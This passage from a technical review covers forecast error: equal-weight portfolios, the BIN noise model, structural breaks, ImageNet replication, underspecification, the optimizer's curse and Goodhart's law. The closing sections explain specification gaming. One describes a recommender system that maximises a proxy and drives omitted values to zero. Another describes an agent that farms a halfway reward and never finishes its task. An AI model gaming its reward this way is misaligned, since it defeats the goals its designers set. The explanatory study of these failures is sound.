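Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. Again no method consistently beat 1/N, but the alternatives, excluding one newly added method, had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio in 19 of 72 comparisons, up from 5 in the original study. At the 10% significance level used, about seven would be expected by chance. Twelve of the 19 wins came from two datasets built on the same twenty portfolios, so those twelve are not independent evidence. Gelmini and Uberti attribute the improvement to more volatile markets.

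They also let the estimation window grow to include all earlier data instead of fixing it at 120 months. This should help if estimation error was the main problem, and in most datasets it did. On US industry portfolios, the Sharpe ratio of Markowitz's original method rose from 0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.22 for equal weights. On the shorter series of US sector returns, it fell slightly, from 0.14 to 0.12. The seven original datasets may not have been unusual. Li studied how the choice of data affects such comparisons and found that Markowitz-type rules significantly beat equal weights in no more than 10% of datasets.

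Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the optimiser's poor results on its inputs. An investor who estimates expected returns from the last five years might forecast that cash will beat stocks because it recently did. When they used averages from much longer samples, or even rough but plausible assumptions, their optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, find that an investor with modest forecasting ability gains substantially from optimising. Both replies defend the optimiser, but they also support the diagnosis that noisy estimates caused its failures. Both address the problem by adding information that a short sample does not contain.

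Investors do not have to choose between the two rules. Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz meets Talmud*, treat 1/N as an estimate with some bias and no variance, and Markowitz's rule (in a suitably scaled version) as one with variance and no bias. They put a share δ of the money into the optimised portfolio and the rest into equal weights. Write B for the loss caused by the bias of 1/N and V for the loss caused by the variance of the optimised weights. The combined loss is

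(1 − δ)²B + δ²V

which is smallest when δ = B/(B + V). If B and V are equal, the best mixture is half and half, and its loss is half that of either rule alone. As data accumulate, V shrinks and δ approaches 1.

In practice the investor also has to estimate δ, but it is only one number. Tu and Zhou simulated an investor with 25 assets and 120 months of data, and measured risk-adjusted annual returns. Markowitz's rule returned −81%, equal weights 3.85%, and the mixture of the two 3.84%. Mixing equal weights with more cautious versions of Markowitz's rule returned up to 5.79%. A wrong model can therefore be useful even to someone who has a better one, because pulling noisy estimates towards it reduces their variance.

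### Bias, information and noise in forecasts

Human forecasts are noisy in a different way. Two people who read the same news can give different probabilities, and nobody can refit a person to fresh data to see how the answer would change. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the BIN model to estimate how much of forecasters' error comes from bias, partial information, and noise.

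They introduce it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who has seen neither toss should say 0.25. One who has seen the first toss should say 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. These forecasts vary, but the variation tracks the outcome, so it counts as information. Bias arises if a forecaster wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time and so says 0.36. Noise arises if a forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for one of the two that matter.

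The table adds each case's expected Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Information here is the covariance between forecast and outcome, and noise is the rest of the forecast's variance.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |
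| Sees the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Sees nothing, believes heads has a 60% chance | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first | 0 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.250 |
| Sees one real and one unrelated toss, trusts both | 0 or 1 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

The last forecaster has the same information as the one who sees only the first toss, but makes twice the error and would do better by always saying 0.25.

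For real events, the model imagines a total Z* of all the signals that bear on the question, including future ones. The event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster's impression of that total is Z, and the definitions become

bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Both totals follow bell curves, and Z* has a variance of 1, so information runs from 0 to 1. The model assumes that forecasters turn their impressions into probabilities as if those impressions contained no bias or noise. The model works on this unlimited scale because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a forecaster whose bias pushes every answer close to 1 has little room left to vary.

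Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for European Union membership. The main analysis uses forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. It averages over the forecasters in a group and over 87 to 191 questions, depending on the groups compared. Nobody measured how much a person's answer would vary by asking them the same question twice.

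Noise was the largest source of error in every group. Removing it accounted for 49 to 56% of the possible improvement in the Brier score, compared with 17 to 35% for removing bias and 15 to 27% for supplying full information. Satopää and colleagues round these to 50, 25 and 25%. Full information in their model means knowing everything that will affect the outcome, including things nobody could know a month ahead. Some of the last 25% is therefore what this report calls irreducible noise, and the forecasters' own noise makes up an even larger share of the error that people could reduce.

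The tournament's experiments support this. One tested a short probability course that taught people to avoid biases such as overconfidence and neglect of base rates. Among people working alone, the course's reduction in noise improved the Brier score by 6.2%, while its reduction in bias improved it by only 0.8%. The superforecasters, the top 2% of each year's participants, also owed about half of their advantage over untrained individuals to lower noise.

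The benefit of removing one problem depends on whether the others are still there, so the percentages need careful reading. Suppose a forecaster with no information says 0 or 1 at random about events that happen half the time, which gives a score of 0.5. Removing the noise leaves a constant forecast of 0.5 and a score of 0.25, and adding full information then brings the score to zero. If the information is added first, the noise obscures it and the score stays at 0.5, so removing the noise afterwards gains the full 0.5. BIN averages over all possible orders, so it attributes 75% of the improvement to removing noise, although removing only the noise would halve the error. The 50% in the tournament is an average of this kind, not an exact measure of how much anyone would gain by removing noise alone.

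### Averages and audits

If noise is the main problem, averaging several people's forecasts should help. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a later study by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, used BIN to find out how it helps. Averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals reduced noise, which lowered the Brier score by about 0.07, but it also added bias and lost information, which raised the score by about 0.02. The net improvement was about 0.05. The bias arises because errors near the ends of the probability scale can only go one way, which pulls the average towards 0.5. Averaging on the model's unbounded scale and then converting the result to a probability removes most of this effect.

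The loss of information is harder to avoid. In the coin game, suppose one forecaster sees the first toss land heads and another sees the second. Each correctly says 0.5, and so does their average, but together they have enough information to be certain. Averaging cannot combine separate pieces of evidence. Prediction markets, in which participants bet on events and the price serves as the forecast, reduced bias and added information as well as reducing noise. For superforecasters, though, averaging did about as well as any other method except shortly before a question was settled. Satopää and colleagues take this to mean that the superforecasters' remaining disagreements were mostly noise.

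Organisations can measure noise in their decisions with a noise audit, which compares several professionals' independent judgments of the same cases. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one at an insurance company in their 2021 book *Noise*. Underwriters set premiums for the same customers, and for a typical pair the two premiums differed by 55% of their average. If one asked for $9,500, the other would ask for $16,700. The typical difference was about five times what the company's executives had expected. Among claims adjusters, who estimate the cost of claims, it was 43%.

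An audit doesn't require knowing the correct premium, so it is useful where the right answer is unknown or takes years to emerge. For the same reason, it cannot detect a shared error. If every underwriter set premiums too low by the same amount for houses on flood plains, the audit would show perfect agreement. Satopää and colleagues suggest that forecasters find out why they disagree by listing the evidence they relied on and weighing each item separately. Two people may have assumed different base rates or chosen different historical parallels, or one of them may have made a mistake.

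### What the noise figure includes

BIN counts any variation unrelated to the outcome as noise, whether or not it is random in the everyday sense, so the tournament doesn't necessarily show that random error matters about twice as much as systematic error. For example, a forecaster might always rate coups in Africa as too likely and coups in Asia as too unlikely, by equal amounts. If the tournament has as many questions about one continent as the other, the average error is zero and BIN finds no bias. It counts these errors as noise, although the forecaster would make the same ones if asked again. BIN can therefore count errors from a mistaken theory of politics, which is a kind of misspecification, as noise.

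Averaging across forecasters partly cancels such errors if their mistaken theories differ, but leaves the error in place if most of them have the same mistaken theory. Asking one person repeatedly would not help. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call the disagreement that comes from differing theories "pattern noise" and argue that much of it is stable. The BIN model allows for forecasters whose impressions move together, but it cannot distinguish shared information from shared misconceptions, and the 50% figure does not separate shared noise from individual noise.

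Overconfidence also counts as noise in BIN, because adding random variation to well-calibrated forecasts in the model makes them too extreme. Many researchers would call overconfidence a bias, since people who consistently give 95% where 80% would be right, and 5% where 20% would be right, make a predictable error. In BIN, bias refers only to probabilities that are too high or too low overall.

Even that overall bias depends on how the researchers worded the questions. Satopää and colleagues recoded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and found that most groups overestimated the chance of change. If they had left half the questions the other way round, overestimating change would have made the probabilities too high on some questions and too low on others. Much of the bias would then have cancelled in the average, as polling errors do across elections, and been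 counted as noise. The 25% attributed to bias therefore measures only one systematic error, a general tendency to expect too much or too little change. Other systematic errors could account for an unknown part of the 50% attributed to noise.

Satopää and colleagues concede that the noise term may contain systematic effects they did not model, or places where the model fits badly. To make this less likely, they tested the model on simulated forecasts and in an experiment where people predicted how computer players would behave in a repeated game. They altered some of the moves people saw, at random for one group and in only one direction for another. The model correctly classified the first change as noise and the second as bias. This is good evidence that the model can distinguish the two when a bias pushes all answers the same way, but it does not show how much of the tournament's noise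 consisted of stable errors that differ from question to question.

Measuring that would require asking the same forecaster the same question several times, which is difficult because people remember their answers. It is much easier with a language model that keeps no memory between queries, and researchers have since applied BIN to such models, as a later section describes.

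## When the world changes after the model is fitted

In February 2007 the Bank of England forecast steady growth in British output to the end of 2009. A year later it forecast a slowdown, but a deep recession followed. Economists call this a forecast failure, meaning that forecasts turn out much less accurate than the model's past fit would suggest. In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) argue that the main cause of forecast failure is a location shift, an unanticipated change in the average level of whatever is being forecast. They argue that wrong assumptions and too little data are usually not the cause.

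### Wrong but reliable

Suppose that y depends on a variable z, whose value is known in advance:

y = θ + β(z − κ) + ε

Here θ is the long-run average of y, κ is the long-run average of z, and ε is noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². A forecaster who has never heard of z predicts θ every time, and the errors are β(z − κ) + ε. Both parts average zero, so the forecasts are unbiased. They are less precise than they could be, because the error variance is σ² plus β² times the variance of z. But the model's errors varied just as much in the past data, so its users get the accuracy they expected. Estimation error adds little, raising the error variance by 2% if the forecaster estimates θ from 50 independent past observations.

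Now suppose that the long-run average moves from θ to θ* just after the forecaster has fitted the model. The forecasts stay at θ, so the average error becomes

θ* − θ

in every period until someone changes the model. A forecaster who knew about z and had the exact value of β would miss by the same amount. If β changes and the two averages do not, that forecaster's errors become more variable but still average zero, because z − κ does.

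This result applies only to failure in the sense of a sudden collapse, so it does not show that misspecification is harmless. The straight line through the parabola misses by the same amount in every new sample, and the engineer who ignores friction gets the wrong efficiency even in a stable world. Castle and colleagues also note some exceptions to the result. A model without an intercept can give biased forecasts even when nothing changes, and a modeller who overlooks correlation between successive errors may calculate intervals that are too narrow, so that ordinary misses look like failures.

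### Which changes do the damage

Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, demonstrate the point with simulated data in which each value depends on the one before:

x(t) = μ + ρx(t − 1) + γz(t) + ε(t)

The long-run average of x is (μ + γκ)/(1 − ρ), where κ is again the average of z. The simulation generated 50 observations with ρ = 0.8 and γ = 1, changed some parameters after the 40th, and restored them five observations later.

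| What goes wrong | Long-run average before and during the change | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The model omits z | 0, 0 | Less precise, within the expected range |
| The model omits z, and ρ falls to 0.4 | 0, 0 | Little further harm |
| ρ falls to 0.4, with μ = 10 and nothing omitted | 50, 17 | Collapse |
| The model omits z, ρ falls to 0.4, and μ jumps from 10 to 50 | 100, 100 | No failure |

In the last row, z averages 10 and almost everything about the model is wrong, but the changes in μ and ρ cancel in the long-run average. Each row is a single random draw, but the algebra gives the same result in general.

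In the third row the forecasts also move the wrong way. The fitted model pulls its forecasts towards 50, so it keeps predicting a recovery as x falls towards 17. Hendry describes a real case in an interview with Ericsson, *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice* (2016). In 1986 a new law made credit easier to get in Britain, and consumers spent more than their income for about three years. The Treasury's models pulled their forecasts back towards the old relationship between spending and income, so they predicted a decline while spending kept rising. Hendry had helped to develop this type of model and accepts part of the blame.

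### Seven sources of forecast error

Clements and Hendry (2010) divide forecast error into seven sources in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*. The middle column of the table below matches them to the kinds of error discussed so far.

| Source | Kind of error | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Averages or trends change during the forecast period | Shift | Bias |
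| Other parameters change during the forecast period | Shift | Mostly variance |
| The model has past averages or trends wrong, for instance because it misses an earlier shift | Misspecification | Bias |
| The model has other relationships wrong, for instance because it omits a variable | Misspecification | Mostly variance |
| The data contain mistakes, especially the latest figures | Measurement error | Bias if the latest figures are too high or too low |
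| The parameters are estimates from a limited sample | Estimation error | Mostly variance |
| Unpredictable events occur | Irreducible noise | Variance |

The second row is the least intuitive. A changed slope multiplies the distance between the latest observation and its long-run average, and that distance is zero on average before the change. Hendry told Ericsson that this became clear midway through a seminar presentation of an early version of the list.

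Bias in this table is the average error over the random disturbances that could follow one particular shift. Over many episodes, with some shifts up and others down, these errors would largely cancel and count as variance, as polling errors do across elections. That cancellation would not reduce a central bank's forecast error during a single recession.

### Correcting after the event

A forecaster can respond to a shift without knowing what caused it. An old method called intercept correction adds the latest error to the next forecast. If the average has moved by δ, each uncorrected error is δ plus noise ε, with an expected square of δ² + σ². After correction, δ cancels and the error is the difference between two successive noise terms, which has an expected square of 2σ² if the terms are independent. The correction therefore removes the bias but doubles the noise variance, so it reduces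 the expected squared error only when the shift is larger than the noise's standard deviation. Adding the average of the last r errors instead lowers the expected square to σ²(1 + 1/r), but the correction then takes r periods to work fully.

Differencing works in a similar way. The forecaster keeps the estimated ρ but discards the estimated long-run average, and predicts the latest value plus ρ times the latest change. Here is what happens in the example where the average falls from 50 to 17, with the noise left out and the old ρ of 0.8 in both methods:

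| Periods after the shift | Outcome | Original model | Differenced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 34.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 27.6 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 24.0 | 16.5 |

Both methods miss by 20 when the shift occurs. Afterwards the original model's forecasts stay about 7 too high, while the differenced model's forecasts approach the outcome even though its ρ is wrong. In a noisy simulation of this kind, Hendry and Mizon found that differencing reduced the typical error over the nine forecasts after the first from 3.8 to 2.0. When nothing shifted, differencing raised the typical error from 0.87 to 1.0, an increase they compare to an insurance premium.

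### British output and unemployment

Castle and colleagues tested such methods on British output. They fitted models to data from 1958 to 2007 and forecast annual growth one quarter ahead from the start of 2008 to mid-2011. The table gives errors in percentage points, and a negative average means growth was below the forecasts on average.

| Method | Average error | Typical (root-mean-square) error |
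|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, which uses only past growth | −1.13 | 1.65 |
| The same with intercept correction | −0.10 | 0.98 |
| Vector autoregression, which adds inflation and interest rates | −1.21 | 2.04 |
| The same after differencing | −0.02 | 1.14 |
| Repeating the latest growth rate | −0.11 | 1.61 |

Based on the first row's figures, squared bias made up about 47% of the autoregression's mean squared error over these 14 quarters. Using the latest growth rate as the forecast removed nearly all the bias, but the typical error barely fell because variance rose by almost as much. The corrected models did better because they kept the quarter-to-quarter pattern of growth estimated from the old data and discarded only the estimated level.

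Castle and colleagues used output figures as published in July 2011, so nobody could have made quite these forecasts at the time. The first official estimates are rougher, and a mistake in the latest figure looks just like the start of a shift, but a forecaster should follow only a real shift.

Unemployment forecasts over roughly the same period gave the opposite result. The largest drop in output would normally have raised unemployment a great deal, but it did not, perhaps because lower interest rates offset lower growth. The ordinary models forecast unemployment well from 2009 to 2014, and intercept correction increased their typical errors by between 22 and 43%. The corrected or very simple methods did better in 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, when the level of unemployment did shift. These comparisons are rough, with only six annual forecasts in each period, but they illustrate why it is hard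 to choose a method. The better choice depends on whether a shift is coming, which none of these methods can predict.

Forecasters could instead wait until a test detects a shift. A Bank of England working paper, *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (2010), found that monitoring for shifts did no harm compared with using all the data, but helped little. Methods that gave less weight to old data worked better, and averaging forecasts was a useful default. However, giving old data less weight leaves fewer effective observations, which increases the estimation error.

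### Is shift a kind of misspecification?

Castle and colleagues write that misspecification rarely causes forecast failure, but also that failure is impossible without it. These claims are consistent because they refer to different periods. The first is about the past, which a model can describe perfectly and still fail after a shift. The second also includes the future. A model that described both perfectly would never fail, so one that fails must have been wrong about some part of the whole period.

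Clements and Hendry make the same point with a step term, a variable that equals zero before a certain date and one afterwards. Suppose the average rises by δ on that date. There is a break in a model that assumes a constant average, but not in one that includes δ times the step term, because that model's parameters are the same before and after. Whether there is a break therefore depends on the model as well as on the world.

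On this view, a shift is misspecification because the model wrongly assumes that the future will resemble the past. But adding the step term in advance would not have helped the forecaster. The term is zero in every observation before the shift, so past data contain no information about δ. The richer model includes the truth and has no approximation error, but nobody can estimate δ before the shift. Adding the term therefore replaces misspecification with estimation error that more past data cannot reduce. The first observation after the shift gives a noisy estimate of δ, and using that estimate amounts to intercept correction.

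Keeping shift as a separate category is clearer because approximation error and estimation error are both defined for a fixed data source. After a shift, the forecaster needs data from a new source.

### A second exam for image classifiers

Machine learning researchers face a related problem when a model does worse on new data than on its original test. The world may have changed, or the original score may have overstated the model's accuracy. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same public test sets for about a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%.

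They split the change in error into three gaps:

old test error − new test error = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + generalisation gap

The adaptivity gap is the part of the old score that comes from tuning models to that particular test set. The distribution gap comes from systematic differences between the old and new images. The generalisation gap comes from random variation in which images were drawn for the new test set. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, this variation accounts for about one point either way, so it cannot explain a drop of 11 points.

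To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. If tuning to the test set had inflated the scores, newer models should have lost more accuracy on the new images. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The models also kept nearly the same ranking. This is good evidence against the worst kind of overfitting to a test set, though it would not reveal tuning that inflated every model's score by the same amount.

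The images were the remaining possible cause. Paid workers had judged whether each candidate picture showed the object in its label. Recht and colleagues used the share of workers who said yes to build three versions of the new ImageNet test, and they removed pictures with wrong labels from all three.

| Average share of workers who selected the image | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) |
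|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 |
| 85% | −3.2 |
| 93% | +2.1 |

The main result uses the 73% version, because the original images scored 71%. But only about ten workers judged each candidate, so its share was a noisy estimate. An image that eight out of ten workers selected might be selected by only 65% of people in general. If the pool of candidates contains more doubtful images than the original test set, matching on the noisy shares lets too many of them in. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the shares again, corrected for this bias, and could account for all but 3.6 points (± 1.5) of an average drop of 11.7 points.

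Much of the drop therefore came from a shift that the replication itself introduced, through estimation error in choosing the pictures. The correction supports Recht and colleagues' view that the images were harder, but leaves less evidence that classifiers fail on a faithful copy of their own test. Some of the remaining drop may come from the labels. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, 2024) discusses a suggestion that the two sets differ in how many pictures contain several objects that could each be a correct answer. In such pictures, a classifier can correctly name an object other than the labelled one and still be marked wrong.

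### Equal scores, different models

A shift can harm some models more than others, even if they were equally good before it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about the same on ordinary test data. Which one it returns depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

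Their simplest example is an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate of β per day and remain infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

so early case counts reveal this difference and almost nothing else about the two parameters. A rate of 0.2 with 10 infectious days gives growth of 0.1 a day, and so does a rate of 0.6 with 2 days. Both fit the early data. In the standard version of this model, however, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the very model they fitted, so nothing was misspecified. The forecast depended on the value of D from which the optimiser happened to start. More precise counts from the same early weeks would barely help, whereas a medical study of how long patients stay infectious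 would.

They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, with different seeds. They also made 30 versions of a larger model, BiT, which had the same initial training and differed only in the final stage of training. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
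| Heavily pixelated images | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Images with severely altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On some of the altered images, accuracy varied among the copies more than ten times as much as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on the altered ones. Still, the seed explains only a small part of the lost accuracy. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, and the copies typically differed from that average by 2.4 points. All 50 copies shared most of this loss, so choosing a different one would not have avoided it.

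Average accuracy understates how much the copies differed. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. D'Amour and colleagues regard their measurements as conservative, because changing the seed explores only a few of the models that would score equally well.

The 2020 paper "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" contrasts underspecification with structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks were informative in the training images, so the best model for those images had to use them, and retraining with another seed would not have helped. With underspecification, some of the models that score equally well already behave well, and developers need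 a further test to find them. For example, language models of that period, tuned to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard measure. But the correlation between their associations of jobs with gender and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

These systems are now obsolete, and their accuracies are not reliable estimates for current ones. In the 2025 and 2026 tests of language models described earlier, seeds also changed the scores on ordinary benchmarks, so models trained in the same way may no longer look equal before conditions change. Training a model several times reveals that variation, but developers of the largest models can seldom afford to do so, and their users get the result of one run.

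The buyer of a smaller system is often in the same position. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random seed in the final stage of training. Two versions were almost equally well calibrated on the four camera types used in training but differed markedly on a fifth type. A clinic using that fifth type would have only one of the ten versions, and its errors would look systematic because the same model would assess every patient.

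## How optimisation turns small errors into systematic ones

Instead of choosing at random, the clinic could test all ten versions on its own patients and buy the one with the best score. The winner will usually do worse in practice than in the test, even though this is a sensible way to choose. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased.

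### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose several options are equally good and an analyst estimates the value of each. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, so any one estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the option with the highest estimate is the one whose error happened to flatter it most. Among ten options, Smith and Winkler calculate, the winner's estimate is too high by 1.54 standard deviations of the error on average. For n options, a good approximation in the same units is

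average overestimate ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

This formula comes from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). It gives about 2.5 for 100 options, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million.

The options do not have to be equally good, as Ben-Haim (2019) shows with a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The chosen option's error (its estimate minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which is zero on average.

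Differences between the options' true values weaken the effect, though less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their simulation of three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing equals one standard deviation of the estimation error, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations rather than the published 0.22. At twice that spacing, the chooser picks the best option 92% of the time, and the average overestimate is still 0.21 standard deviations.

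Selection thus turns variance into bias, because errors that cancel when averaged over all the options do not cancel when averaged over the winners. Unlike approximation error, this bias shrinks with more data, because it is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. Four times as many test patients per version would halve it. The same effect inflated the Sharpe ratios of the portfolios optimised in hindsight, and Recht and colleagues looked for it in their adaptivity gap.

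An error shared equally by all the options doesn't change which one wins. If the clinic's test patients happen to be easy cases, all ten versions score too high and none gains an advantage. Positive correlation between the errors therefore reduces the optimizer's curse, but the winner's score is still wrong by the shared amount.

### Shrinking the estimates

In a blog post, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse does not make the choice itself a bad one. If all the estimates are equally precise, picking the highest is still the best anyone can do. The mistake is to believe the number attached to it. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of how much such options usually vary. With bell curves for both the true values and the errors, the corrected estimate is

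m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

V is the raw estimate, m is the average value of options of this kind, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If τ and σ are equal, the formula halves the distance between each estimate and the average. The table shows why this is right. All its values are measured from the average option, in units of σ.

| Options compared | Winner's average estimate | Winner's average true value |
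|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

With errors of this kind, a wider search increases the gap between the chosen option's estimated value and its true value. But the true value also rises, so more optimisation still produces better results.

When estimates differ in precision, the correction can also change the choice. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, describes ten boxes of gold coins with their contents written on labels. One label is exact and reads 50. Each of the other nine is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5 among these nine labels, and their actual variance is about 71.5. The variance of the contents is therefore probably only about 5, so the formula keeps 7% of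 each label's distance from the average of 48.6. This lowers the estimate of 60 to about 49 and makes the exact box the better choice, which is correct because the other nine boxes each held 45 coins.

The prior came from the nine labels themselves, because there were enough comparable boxes to show how much they vary. Someone assessing a single unprecedented project has no comparable projects to draw on, and Ben-Haim's main objection to the Bayesian remedy is that it is unclear where the probabilities should come from.

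The correction also depends on having the right model of the errors. Suppose the options vary as in the table, but a fault in the scoring software adds 20 points to one option in every thousand, regardless of quality. The winner among 100 options is then worth 1.6 on average. The winner among 3,000 is worth only about 0.6, because a search of that size nearly always turns up a faulty score. Halving a score of 20 still leaves an estimate of 10 for an option close to average.

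*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that when a measure equals the goal plus an error, the harm from heavy optimisation depends on how the error is distributed. If the error follows a bell curve, the harm is very weak. If the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, meaning that huge errors are more common than huge true values, the options with the very highest scores tend to get worse as the score rises. Noise alone can therefore make optimisation harmful if it is occasionally enormous. Ordinary tests rarely show which kind of error is present, because a modest sample contains few extreme errors.

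### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts a case from Hanoi under French rule. The authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

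Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

| Kind | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy reflects the goal plus something unrelated, and selection favours both | A coach picks basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds | Longer answers were better in the training data, but the optimised answers are longer than any of those |
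| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together only because of a third factor | Informative answers tend to be long, so a writer pads an answer without adding information |
| Adversarial | Somebody manipulates the proxy | Hanoi's rat catchers breed rats for their tails |

The optimizer's curse is the regressional kind, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the easiest to beat because Bayesian shrinkage deals with it. Regressional failure differs from estimation error, though, because height would be an imperfect guide to skill even if the coach measured every player to the millimetre. The other three kinds concern the structure of the situation. Extremal failure resembles the shifts of the previous section, except that the optimiser causes the shift by seeking out unusual cases. A proxy can therefore pass every test on ordinary cases but fail as soon as someone optimises it.

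### A proxy that leaves something out

Some proxies fail even without noise. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a system that optimises some of the things people care about and has no information about the rest. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation service value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and space are limited, the squares of these four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue plus engagement quality.

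Suppose the service starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement and 7 for each of the others, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises until all four are at 5, for a total of 20, the best possible result. The proxy can still go up, so the system continues. It ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the others, a total of 14.1, which is lower than the 16 it started with.

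In this example the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, the loss can grow without limit. Their main condition is, roughly, that any change to the world becomes either impossible or very bad if taken far enough. Diminishing returns are the typical reason, since each extra unit of revenue is worth less while the well-being given up for it matters as much as before or more. Under that condition, the result holds for every proxy that omits an attribute and every method that keeps increasing the proxy towards its maximum. If a unit of revenue were always worth twice the well-being it displaced, the theorem would not apply, and maximising revenue would keep raising total value.

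The system in this model measures revenue and engagement perfectly, so none of the loss is estimation error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy leaves out, which is hard to do without a list of those things. The other is to keep revising the proxy so that it always contains whatever currently matters most per unit of resource. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right targets at the start, but the designers should stop the system when everything reaches 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revision works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the rate of revision. People must also remain able to revise the proxy.

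*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small reward in the wrong place can also lead an agent to neglect its final goal. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching the final goal, then spends about 1,000 steps elsewhere before it can try again, and the designers add a reward of 5 for each step spent at a useful halfway point. Pursuing the final goal then yields about 0.1 per step on average, whereas staying at the halfway point indefinitely yields 5. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore never finishes the task, even though the proxy gives a much larger reward for the final goal than for the halfway point.

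### Optimising against a learned reward

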